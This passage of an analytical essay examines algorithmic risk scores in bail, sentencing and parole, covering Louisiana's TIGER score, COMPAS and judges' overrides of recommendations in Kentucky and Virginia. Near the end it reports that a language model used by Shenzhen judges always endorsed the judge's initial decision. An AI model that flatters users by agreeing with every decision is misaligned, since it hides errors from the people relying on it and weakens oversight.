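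Ranking is a fairer test for rare events, and the formulas ranked people by risk more accurately than human judges did. In one set of cases from a south-western state, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten additional facts about each person, such as their work and drinking. The half that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R included 74%, and the riskiest half according to the researchers' own model included 80%. The additional facts improved the model's ranking but improved the participants' ranking little or not at all.

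These participants were not judges, who might know better what to look for. But they received only consistent, relevant facts, whereas a judge also has to cope with a victim's distress and a defendant's sullen face. In their 2026 review of the whole field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results as mixed. People sometimes do as well as the formulas and sometimes do worse, and the original amateurs probably did well because of the feedback.

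None of these experiments tested a language model. According to the review, advanced methods help most with rich material such as text, while risk scores use only a few simple facts. This may be why elaborate formulas have not clearly beaten simple ones. A model that read a prisoner's whole file might do better than either kind of formula. Researchers could test this by giving it the files of people released years ago, provided the files did not reveal what happened after release.

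### Louisiana's parole score

A prisoner has had years to change by the time he applies for parole. In Louisiana, a score now determines whether most prisoners may even tell the parole board about those years.

The score is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it about a decade ago to work out which prisoners needed counselling or job training. It could also help a prisoner whose crime sounded unforgivable. Andrew Hundley got life without parole for a murder he committed at 15. According to LSU, a low score helped a lawyer at the university win his release in 2016.

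A law that Governor Jeff Landry signed in 2024 changed how the score is used, so that only prisoners rated as low-risk can now have an ordinary parole hearing. The state abolished parole almost entirely for crimes committed after 1 August 2024, so this rule applies to people already in prison. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. Seven experts said that no other state used scores to rule out so many people automatically.

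One of those people was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. In prison he had trained for a trade, attended anger management classes, signed up for drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, the prison wrote to say that his score was moderate and he was no longer eligible.

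Most of what TIGER counts is in the past:

| What the score counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The prisoner's crimes | Classes and treatment in prison |
| His age at first arrest | A trade he has learned there |
| His earlier jobs | The warden's opinion of him |
| Marijuana convictions | |
| Earlier parole violations | |

Alexander had once broken his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and three decades later this still counted heavily against him. The robber would face the same difficulty, because his age at first arrest will always be 22, even if he is a very different man at 31.

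Facts like these can still predict crime, and a man who uses a wheelchair can still sell drugs. But designers can include other facts about a person in a risk score. For example, the version of COMPAS that New York's parole board uses includes a prisoner's education and his plans for after release.

Before the law changed, Louisiana's board could release someone despite their score. In 2021 it considered Alonzo Allen, who had the same score as Alexander and a similar record. His warden said that Allen had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche', asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was sober and driving a truck full-time.

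Allen's success is weaker evidence of the board's insight than it looks. If 40 in 100 men with his score would reoffend, a board that released all such men without assessing them individually would still be right about most of them. The extra classes are a better sign, though he may have taken them with the parole hearing in mind.

The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) has figures for many more people. About 23% of those the board released returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners. Supervision after release may explain some of the difference. The rest presumably comes from the board's choices and the eligibility rules. Because the tracking takes five years, the board must have made most of those choices before 2024, while people with moderate scores could still get a hearing.

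### What has happened since

The board now releases far fewer people. The earlier figures below come from a January 2026 ProPublica investigation, and the later ones come from the board's report.

| | The two years before Landry took office | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 734 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings | 48% | 25% |

The score explains only part of this. An earlier reform had caused a temporary surge in parole, which was already fading. Prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one, and the panel must be unanimous. The board also says that a larger share of the state's prisoners have committed violent crimes. If its members had kept granting 48% of requests, they would have released about 350 people from those 734 hearings, nearly twice as many as they did.

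So a hearing before people does not guarantee that they will care whether someone has changed. Tyrone Charles also went to prison for armed robbery, at about the same age as the robber, and a judge gave him 50 years as a repeat offender. At 53 he apologised to his victim and told the panel that he had learned the value of other people's lives. Two members voted to release him. The third, Steve Prator, had been the local police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery. He voted against release, which was enough to keep Charles in prison.

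The legislature has also made an exception to the low-risk rule. In 2025 it created a special panel to parole immigrants for deportation, even if they lack a low score or a clean disciplinary record. ProPublica reports that the panel spent a few minutes on each of nine men's cases in August and released them all. One had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide and obstruction of justice. The board's director says that such cases are fundamentally different, and a deported man is less of a danger to Louisiana unless he returns.

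Many of the people whom the score bars from parole will still leave prison early, because Louisiana also releases prisoners automatically for good behaviour. The parole board has started to assess these prisoners' risks and needs and set conditions for their supervision, which is close to TIGER's original purpose. The board also expects more prisoners to ask for a commutation, a shorter sentence that the governor can grant if four board members recommend it. If they do, the score will have moved some decisions from the board to the governor, who has even more discretion.

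The rule was still in force in May 2026, when *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More for Years* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) examined what the state's new policies would cost. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the rule may be unconstitutional, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence and states may not make a sentence harsher retroactively.

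### Software that checks the parole board

In 2011 New York's legislature told the parole board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted COMPAS. Critics said the board kept refusing parole to low-risk prisoners because of their original crimes. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, used a program to estimate the harm from these refusals, but said they were not proposing to let it decide who gets parole.

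The researchers trained the program on 4,168 men released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each to predict arrests over the next three years. The selective labels problem was severe because the parole board had refused most applicants. The researchers could not repeat the New York bail method because they didn't know which board members had heard which case. But many of the men the board refused were released later, when their sentences ended. For 6,784 of these men, the program's predictions were accurate for arrests in general and slightly too low for violent ones. In 2017 the board released 31% of applicants, up from about 20%, and the program also did fairly well on this larger group.

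To be safe, Laqueur and Copus then assumed that the men refused parole were twice as risky as predicted. Even so, they estimated that the board could have granted parole more than twice as often without increasing arrests, or released the same number of people and roughly halved their arrests. Either way, it could have eliminated racial disparities in release.

The board might answer that it considers more than risk. It may lawfully refuse to release a low-risk murderer because it thinks he has not yet served enough time, and Laqueur and Copus accept that their figures measure the effect of such laws as well as the board's mistakes. But a legislature that knows how many low-risk people its parole board keeps in prison can better decide whether what they deserve is reason enough to keep them there.

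Software can also look for individual cases that went wrong. Kristen Bell and colleagues (2021) used transcripts of California parole hearings to develop what they call the "Recon Approach", for reconnaissance and reconsideration. Laqueur and Venancio report in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* that more than 35,000 prisoners in the state are serving life sentences with the possibility of parole. In the Recon Approach, a program analyzes the transcripts to identify which facts usually lead to release. Officials can then check whether improper factors seem to affect the results and reconsider any refusal that doesn't fit the pattern.

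If the robber has done everything that usually persuades the board and it still turns him down, the program would flag his case and a person would reread the transcript. The reviewer might find that the board was hasty, or that the robber said something chilling about the cashier that the program failed to understand. A mistake by the software would then waste an hour of the reviewer's time, whereas in Louisiana it can deny a prisoner his hearing. The review could be worth that hour, because Wang (2025) reports in *Parole in Perspective* that boards in some states refuse eight applicants in ten, sometimes for unclear reasons, and that the next hearing may be up to 15 years away.

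The approach compares the board's decisions with its past ones, so it can miss a long-standing bias. If the board has always been too hard on prisoners who can't express themselves well, refusing another one will look normal.

### Statistics and the individual

Many people feel that it is wrong to use any such figures to decide a person's fate, however accurate they are. Loomis made this complaint about his COMPAS scores. Solove and Matsumi trace the attitude behind such scores to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century pioneer of statistics. Quetelet was pleased that the peculiarities of individuals become "effaced" in large numbers, but a prisoner might reasonably want the board to consider what is particular to him.

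Experts often say that a score can predict that 40 of 100 prisoners will reoffend, but not which 40. That is true, and it is just as true of parole boards, because anyone who predicts a person's future from a fact about them is relying on how things went for other people. A judge who thinks that armed robbers usually reoffend is also reasoning from a group, and a badly chosen one, because she meets the robbers who come back to court and seldom hears of the others. Even the warden's praise for Allen helps to predict his behaviour only if men who take extra classes tend to stay out of trouble.

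A better version of the objection is that the score leaves out facts that would change the forecast. Suppose 100 prisoners are each scored as having a 40% chance of reoffending, and 40 of them would reoffend. Of the 30 who have completed drug treatment, 6 would reoffend, compared with 34 of the 70 who have not. The score is calibrated for the whole group, but it is twice too high for those who finished treatment (20%) and too low for the rest (49%). A board that also asks about treatment will therefore predict reoffending more accurately than one that reads only the score.

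The designers could add treatment to the formula, but the same objection would apply to any other fact it left out. Everybody belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of reoffending, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. If the formula included every detail of the robber's life, he would be the only member of his group, and there would be no statistics about it.

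At some point, then, somebody has to judge which details matter. The best argument for a human decision-maker is that a person can respond to a fact that no designer thought of. But the experimental results on how well people do this are discouraging. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study received ten more relevant facts about each person and did no better than if they had never seen them. The judges in New York were free to consider everything, and they jailed people from every level of risk. The argument that people can treat a defendant as an individual has to be weighed against evidence that they often judge him mainly by his latest charge.

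The mistakes that come from relying on group figures also fall unevenly. Suppose a score rates 500 of 1,000 defendants from one neighbourhood as high-risk, and 200 of 1,000 from another. In both places the police later rearrest 40% of the high-risk people and 10% of the others, so the score means the same thing in both. Of the 750 defendants in the first neighbourhood who are not rearrested, 300 (40%) had been labelled high-risk. In the second, it was 120 of 840 (14%). COMPAS showed a similar pattern by race. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that Black defendants in Florida who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been misclassified as higher-risk.

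No designer can remove this difference while keeping the meaning of the score the same across groups, unless the groups have equal rates of rearrest or the score is perfect. A peaceful man from the first neighbourhood runs a greater risk of jail because of what other people there have done, or because the police patrol his street more often. His complaint is real, but it would apply equally to a judge who relied on the same records.

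The most unfair part of Alexander's case seems to be that nothing he did in prison could have changed his score. Two scores might predict equally well, one based on a man's age at first arrest and the other on his conduct over the past five years. The second gives him a reason to behave well and some control over what happens to him. Most people would think it fairer, although both scores are statistics about groups.

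A prisoner who has done what the board asked may also deserve a hearing, even if his classes turn out to predict nothing. The state offered the possibility of release as a reason to take them, and he kept his side of the arrangement. Better forecasting would not change that. A legislature can still decide that safety comes first and deny him the hearing, but it ought to say so before he spends ten years earning it.

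These considerations matter very little at a bail hearing. The robber has had no time to change between his arrest on Tuesday and the hearing on Wednesday, and a well-tested formula would probably forecast his behaviour better than a judge who has ten minutes and is thinking about the gun. But by the time he applies for parole, the facts such a formula would have used are nine years old.

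## Does a human final decision preserve discretion?

Most current laws leave the decision to a judge even where a formula forecasts better than she does, on the assumption that whoever makes the final decision is exercising judgment. That assumption can fail if she approves whatever the formula recommends, or if her overrides make decisions less accurate or less equal. Economists have looked for both problems in American courts, where some judges have had risk scores for more than twenty years.

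### A recommendation that told judges nothing new

Kentucky provides the clearest evidence that advice can change a judge's decision without giving the judge new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions there from March 2011 to June 2013. Within a day of each booking, a court officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged crime. The officer could also mention a computed risk level of low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within minutes.

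In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The state did not change how it calculated risk levels. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for these defendants, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. This suggests that the recommendations did more than inform judges.

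The law also required judges to discuss the risk level, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she found that the recommendation alone raised the rate of lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. That is only five or six percentage points, because few of them had been getting lenient bail before. Even people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors got lenient bail about 15 percentage points more often, though any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

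Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. But judges may also have been following a new statute, and the figures fit both explanations. The cut-off was a political choice that put 90% of cases in the lenient group, when judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32%. A judge who accepted it was deferring to the legislature at least as much as to a formula.

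Evidence from Virginia lends more support to the idea that risk scores give judges cover for leniency. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied two scores that the state introduced for sentencing. The score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after it was introduced. Several judges told the researchers that they felt safer being lenient when a low score supported leniency.

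### How often judges say no

None of this amounts to rubber-stamping. Virginia's other score, used statewide from July 2002, covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions, so it would not have applied to the robber. A ticked box on the cover sheet showed the judge which offenders it had marked as lowest-risk and suitable for "diversion", which meant probation instead of jail, or probation or a short jail term instead of prison.

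Stevenson and Doleac compared Virginia offenders whose risk scores were just low enough for a recommended alternative to incarceration with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups were nearly identical in other ways, so any difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one. In a survey, 38% of Virginia judges said they relied mainly on their own experience.

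The influence of these tools may also fade. Virginia's judges appeared to use the score less over time. In Kentucky, more than half of the initial increase in releases had disappeared by 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Kentucky's release rate rose by 4 percentage points, while Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised it by 37.

A randomised trial reported by Imai and colleagues in 2023 gives the most direct test of whether a score changes the quality of decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first such trial in real courts. Judges saw the defendant's PSA score in some of the 1,891 cases and decided the others without it. When they had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But they were lenient to people who reoffended, and harsh to people who would not have, about as often with the score as without it. The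 result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

Judges followed the advice 70% of the time, but they might have made most of those decisions anyway, so the figure doesn't prove deference. The trial also doesn't show that judges would ignore better advice, because the PSA had made more mistakes than unaided judges and they had little to gain from following it more closely. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research so far shows no sign of over-reliance. That is reassuring about simple scores in a few American courts, where nearly all the good studies come from.

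### Leniency for the young

Judges in Virginia rejected more than half of a program's recommendations, so they still had discretion. It is harder to assess how they used it. When they were given a risk score in drug, theft and fraud cases, sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. These changes cancelled out, so the number of people in jail or prison did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending.

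Age is part of the reason. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, more than the nine points added by five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. Judges didn't accept that weighting and were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert an offender under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same recommended sentence.

After the score was introduced, young offenders' chance of being incarcerated still rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. It would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young offenders' sentences.

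Youth can lessen an offender's blame, which the score did not measure, so the judges' leniency may have been justified even if it looks like a mistake when only reoffending is counted. A human final decision is supposed to protect this kind of discretion, but some of it belonged to prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and in many of these the two sides had already agreed on a sentence that the judge only had to approve.

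### Knowledge, aims and mistakes

Suppose a program recommends releasing the robber on bail and the judge jails him. The judge may have private information that the program lacked, because the cashier told the court that he has been waiting outside her home. The judge may have a different aim from the one bail law allows, because she believes that anyone who points a gun at a shop worker should spend some time in jail. Or the judge may be making an error, because another defendant she released stabbed someone last week and she is now nervous about everybody. The court's data would look the same in all three cases.

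Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score to test whether judges departed from Virginia's score because they knew more about an offender's risk. If so, the departures should have matched the new score better, but they didn't. However, the new score also used only recorded facts, so it could not reflect anything a judge had noticed in court.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used a better method in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who by law could consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compare those 80 with the 80 who have the lowest algorithmic risk scores. The two groups will be the same if the judge agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier and overrides it only because she prefers to jail fewer people. If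 14 of her 80 miss court or are arrested again, compared with 12 of the algorithm's, she is worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release. If only 10 of hers do, she is using helpful information that the scores don't capture.

To estimate how the people the judge jailed would have behaved if released, the researchers looked at similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York.

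On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The successful judges did not succeed by interfering less. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics and years of experience. These are the differences that Angelova and colleagues did find:

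| | Judges who beat the algorithm | Judges who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work in law enforcement | Much less common | More common |
| Factors they said they weighed more | Mental health, drug use, the defendant's finances | Demographic factors such as race |
| Conditions they set more often | Treatment or counselling | Cash bail |
| After a different defendant's arrest for a violent crime | Reacted much less | Jailed more low-risk people |

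The researchers then trained a second program to imitate the judges using only recorded facts. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever they added from outside the record must have helped. The other judges did worse than theirs, so what they added was mostly noise. For example, they jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will return to court.

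A judge whose aim differs from the algorithm's might look incompetent on this measure. If she deliberately spares the young, she will release some risky people whom the algorithm would jail. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within groups, including groups of similar age, since a preference for the young can't explain a poor choice between two 22-year-olds. The results were much the same, and they also held for each type of misconduct separately. The method would still miss aims that those groups don't capture, such as sparing defendants who look after a sick parent.

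The study covered 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. The estimates allow for chance, but six is a small sample for learning what makes a good judge. The same test wouldn't work for the robber's sentence, because sentencing judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once. If the judge gives him less time than his risk suggests, she may have misjudged the risk or decided that he deserved less, and we couldn't tell which from later arrests.

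### Unequal overrides

Overrides can also open a gap between groups that the advice alone would not have created. In an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores got lenient bail about equally often before the recommendations were introduced. Afterwards, white defendants got it about 10 percentage points more often, although both groups received the same recommendation. If judges had followed the recommendations in every case, the gap between all Black and all white defendants would have been 3.3 points instead of the actual 9.3.

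Most of this racial difference arose because judges in counties with many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation than judges elsewhere did, not because judges treated people in the same courtroom differently. When the comparison allowed for each judge's own response, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A judge who checked her own record for bias might therefore find none and still be contributing to a statewide disparity that a review of individual overrides would miss.

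In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state. But among the judges who seemed to respond to it most, sentences for Black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score in a white defendant. If judges had always followed the score, they would have removed this difference in leniency, but the difference in scores would still have contributed to the disparity.

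### Changing how the advice arrives

Kentucky in effect tested whether giving judges a recommendation, rather than only a risk level, changes their decisions. The recommendation had an effect of its own, so a court that wants its judges to think for themselves could leave it out, while a legislature that wants to change what judges do has reason to include it.

Another common proposal is to make judges give reasons when they override a recommendation. The effect depends largely on how demanding the rule is. A Kentucky judge could satisfy such a rule by saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. In Virginia, judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and about 80% of sentences stayed inside them. Judges needed no written reason to refuse a recommended diversion, because the ordinary jail or prison sentence was still within the guidelines, and they refused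 more than half the time. The comparison is rough, because it is easier to stay within a range of sentences than to follow a single recommendation. It suggests that requiring written reasons discourages departures, but the requirement would discourage good departures as well as bad ones.

Written reasons would be more useful as evidence. If the judge writes that the robber has been waiting outside the cashier's home, somebody can check whether he has. If she writes that he is only 22, an appeal court can decide whether youth is a proper consideration. A few thousand such notes would make it much easier for researchers to separate what judges know from what they are trying to achieve, at least where judges know their reasons and report them honestly.

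Explaining the score to judges might also help. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges called themselves "very familiar" with their risk tool. A judge who sees "high risk" may think worse of a defendant's character without realising that the label is mostly due to his age, and so punish him for his youth when she might otherwise have been lenient because of it. But the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had training in the scoring system and a list of every factor in it, and nine in ten still made things worse when they overrode it.

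Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to look for what the successful ones look for, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail, and restricting the least skilled judges. Restricting only some judges would be awkward because two defendants with the same score would have different chances of persuading the court, depending on the judge.

A judge could also record a provisional decision before she sees the advice. None of these studies tested this, because the advice came first in all of them. A court could test it cheaply by having judges record a provisional decision first in a randomly chosen half of its cases.

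### Advice in fluent prose

A number alone gives a judge little reason to change her mind. In one laboratory experiment cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. A language model also supplies arguments, which she can adopt as her own. Nielsen and colleagues warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can anchor a person's thinking. A judge who asked a chatbot about a defendant's sentence might move toward its figure without noticing, and the usual chat window would leave the court no record that this had happened.

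The Shenzhen judges who decided first and then asked a model to justify the result kept their discretion, since the model did not choose the outcome. Deciding first also guards against anchoring, but it doesn't protect against a model that agrees with every decision. Writing a judgment tests the decision, because a judge who can't find a good reason for a four-year sentence may realise that it should be three. John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, who studied the court, observed that the model always supported the judge's initial decision, so she could easily overlook errors consistent with it.

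It also weakens the case for requiring judges to give reasons. If the judge in the robbery case overrides a recommendation and has a model write the explanation, it will read well whether she acted on something the cashier said or on a bad mood. An appeal court or a researcher would have trouble telling which it was.

Nielsen and colleagues want courts to replace the chat window with software that makes errors easier to notice. A tool for long files could keep the whole text on the screen and highlight the important passages, so that a judge who doubts the selection can read the rest. A research tool could mark the citations that several answers share. Both tools would keep a record of the judge's questions and the answers she received. The designs are sensible, but the argument for them rests mainly on how people read and reason in general. A trial to test them would have to plant mistakes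 in the model's answers and count how many the judges caught with the chat window and with the new software.
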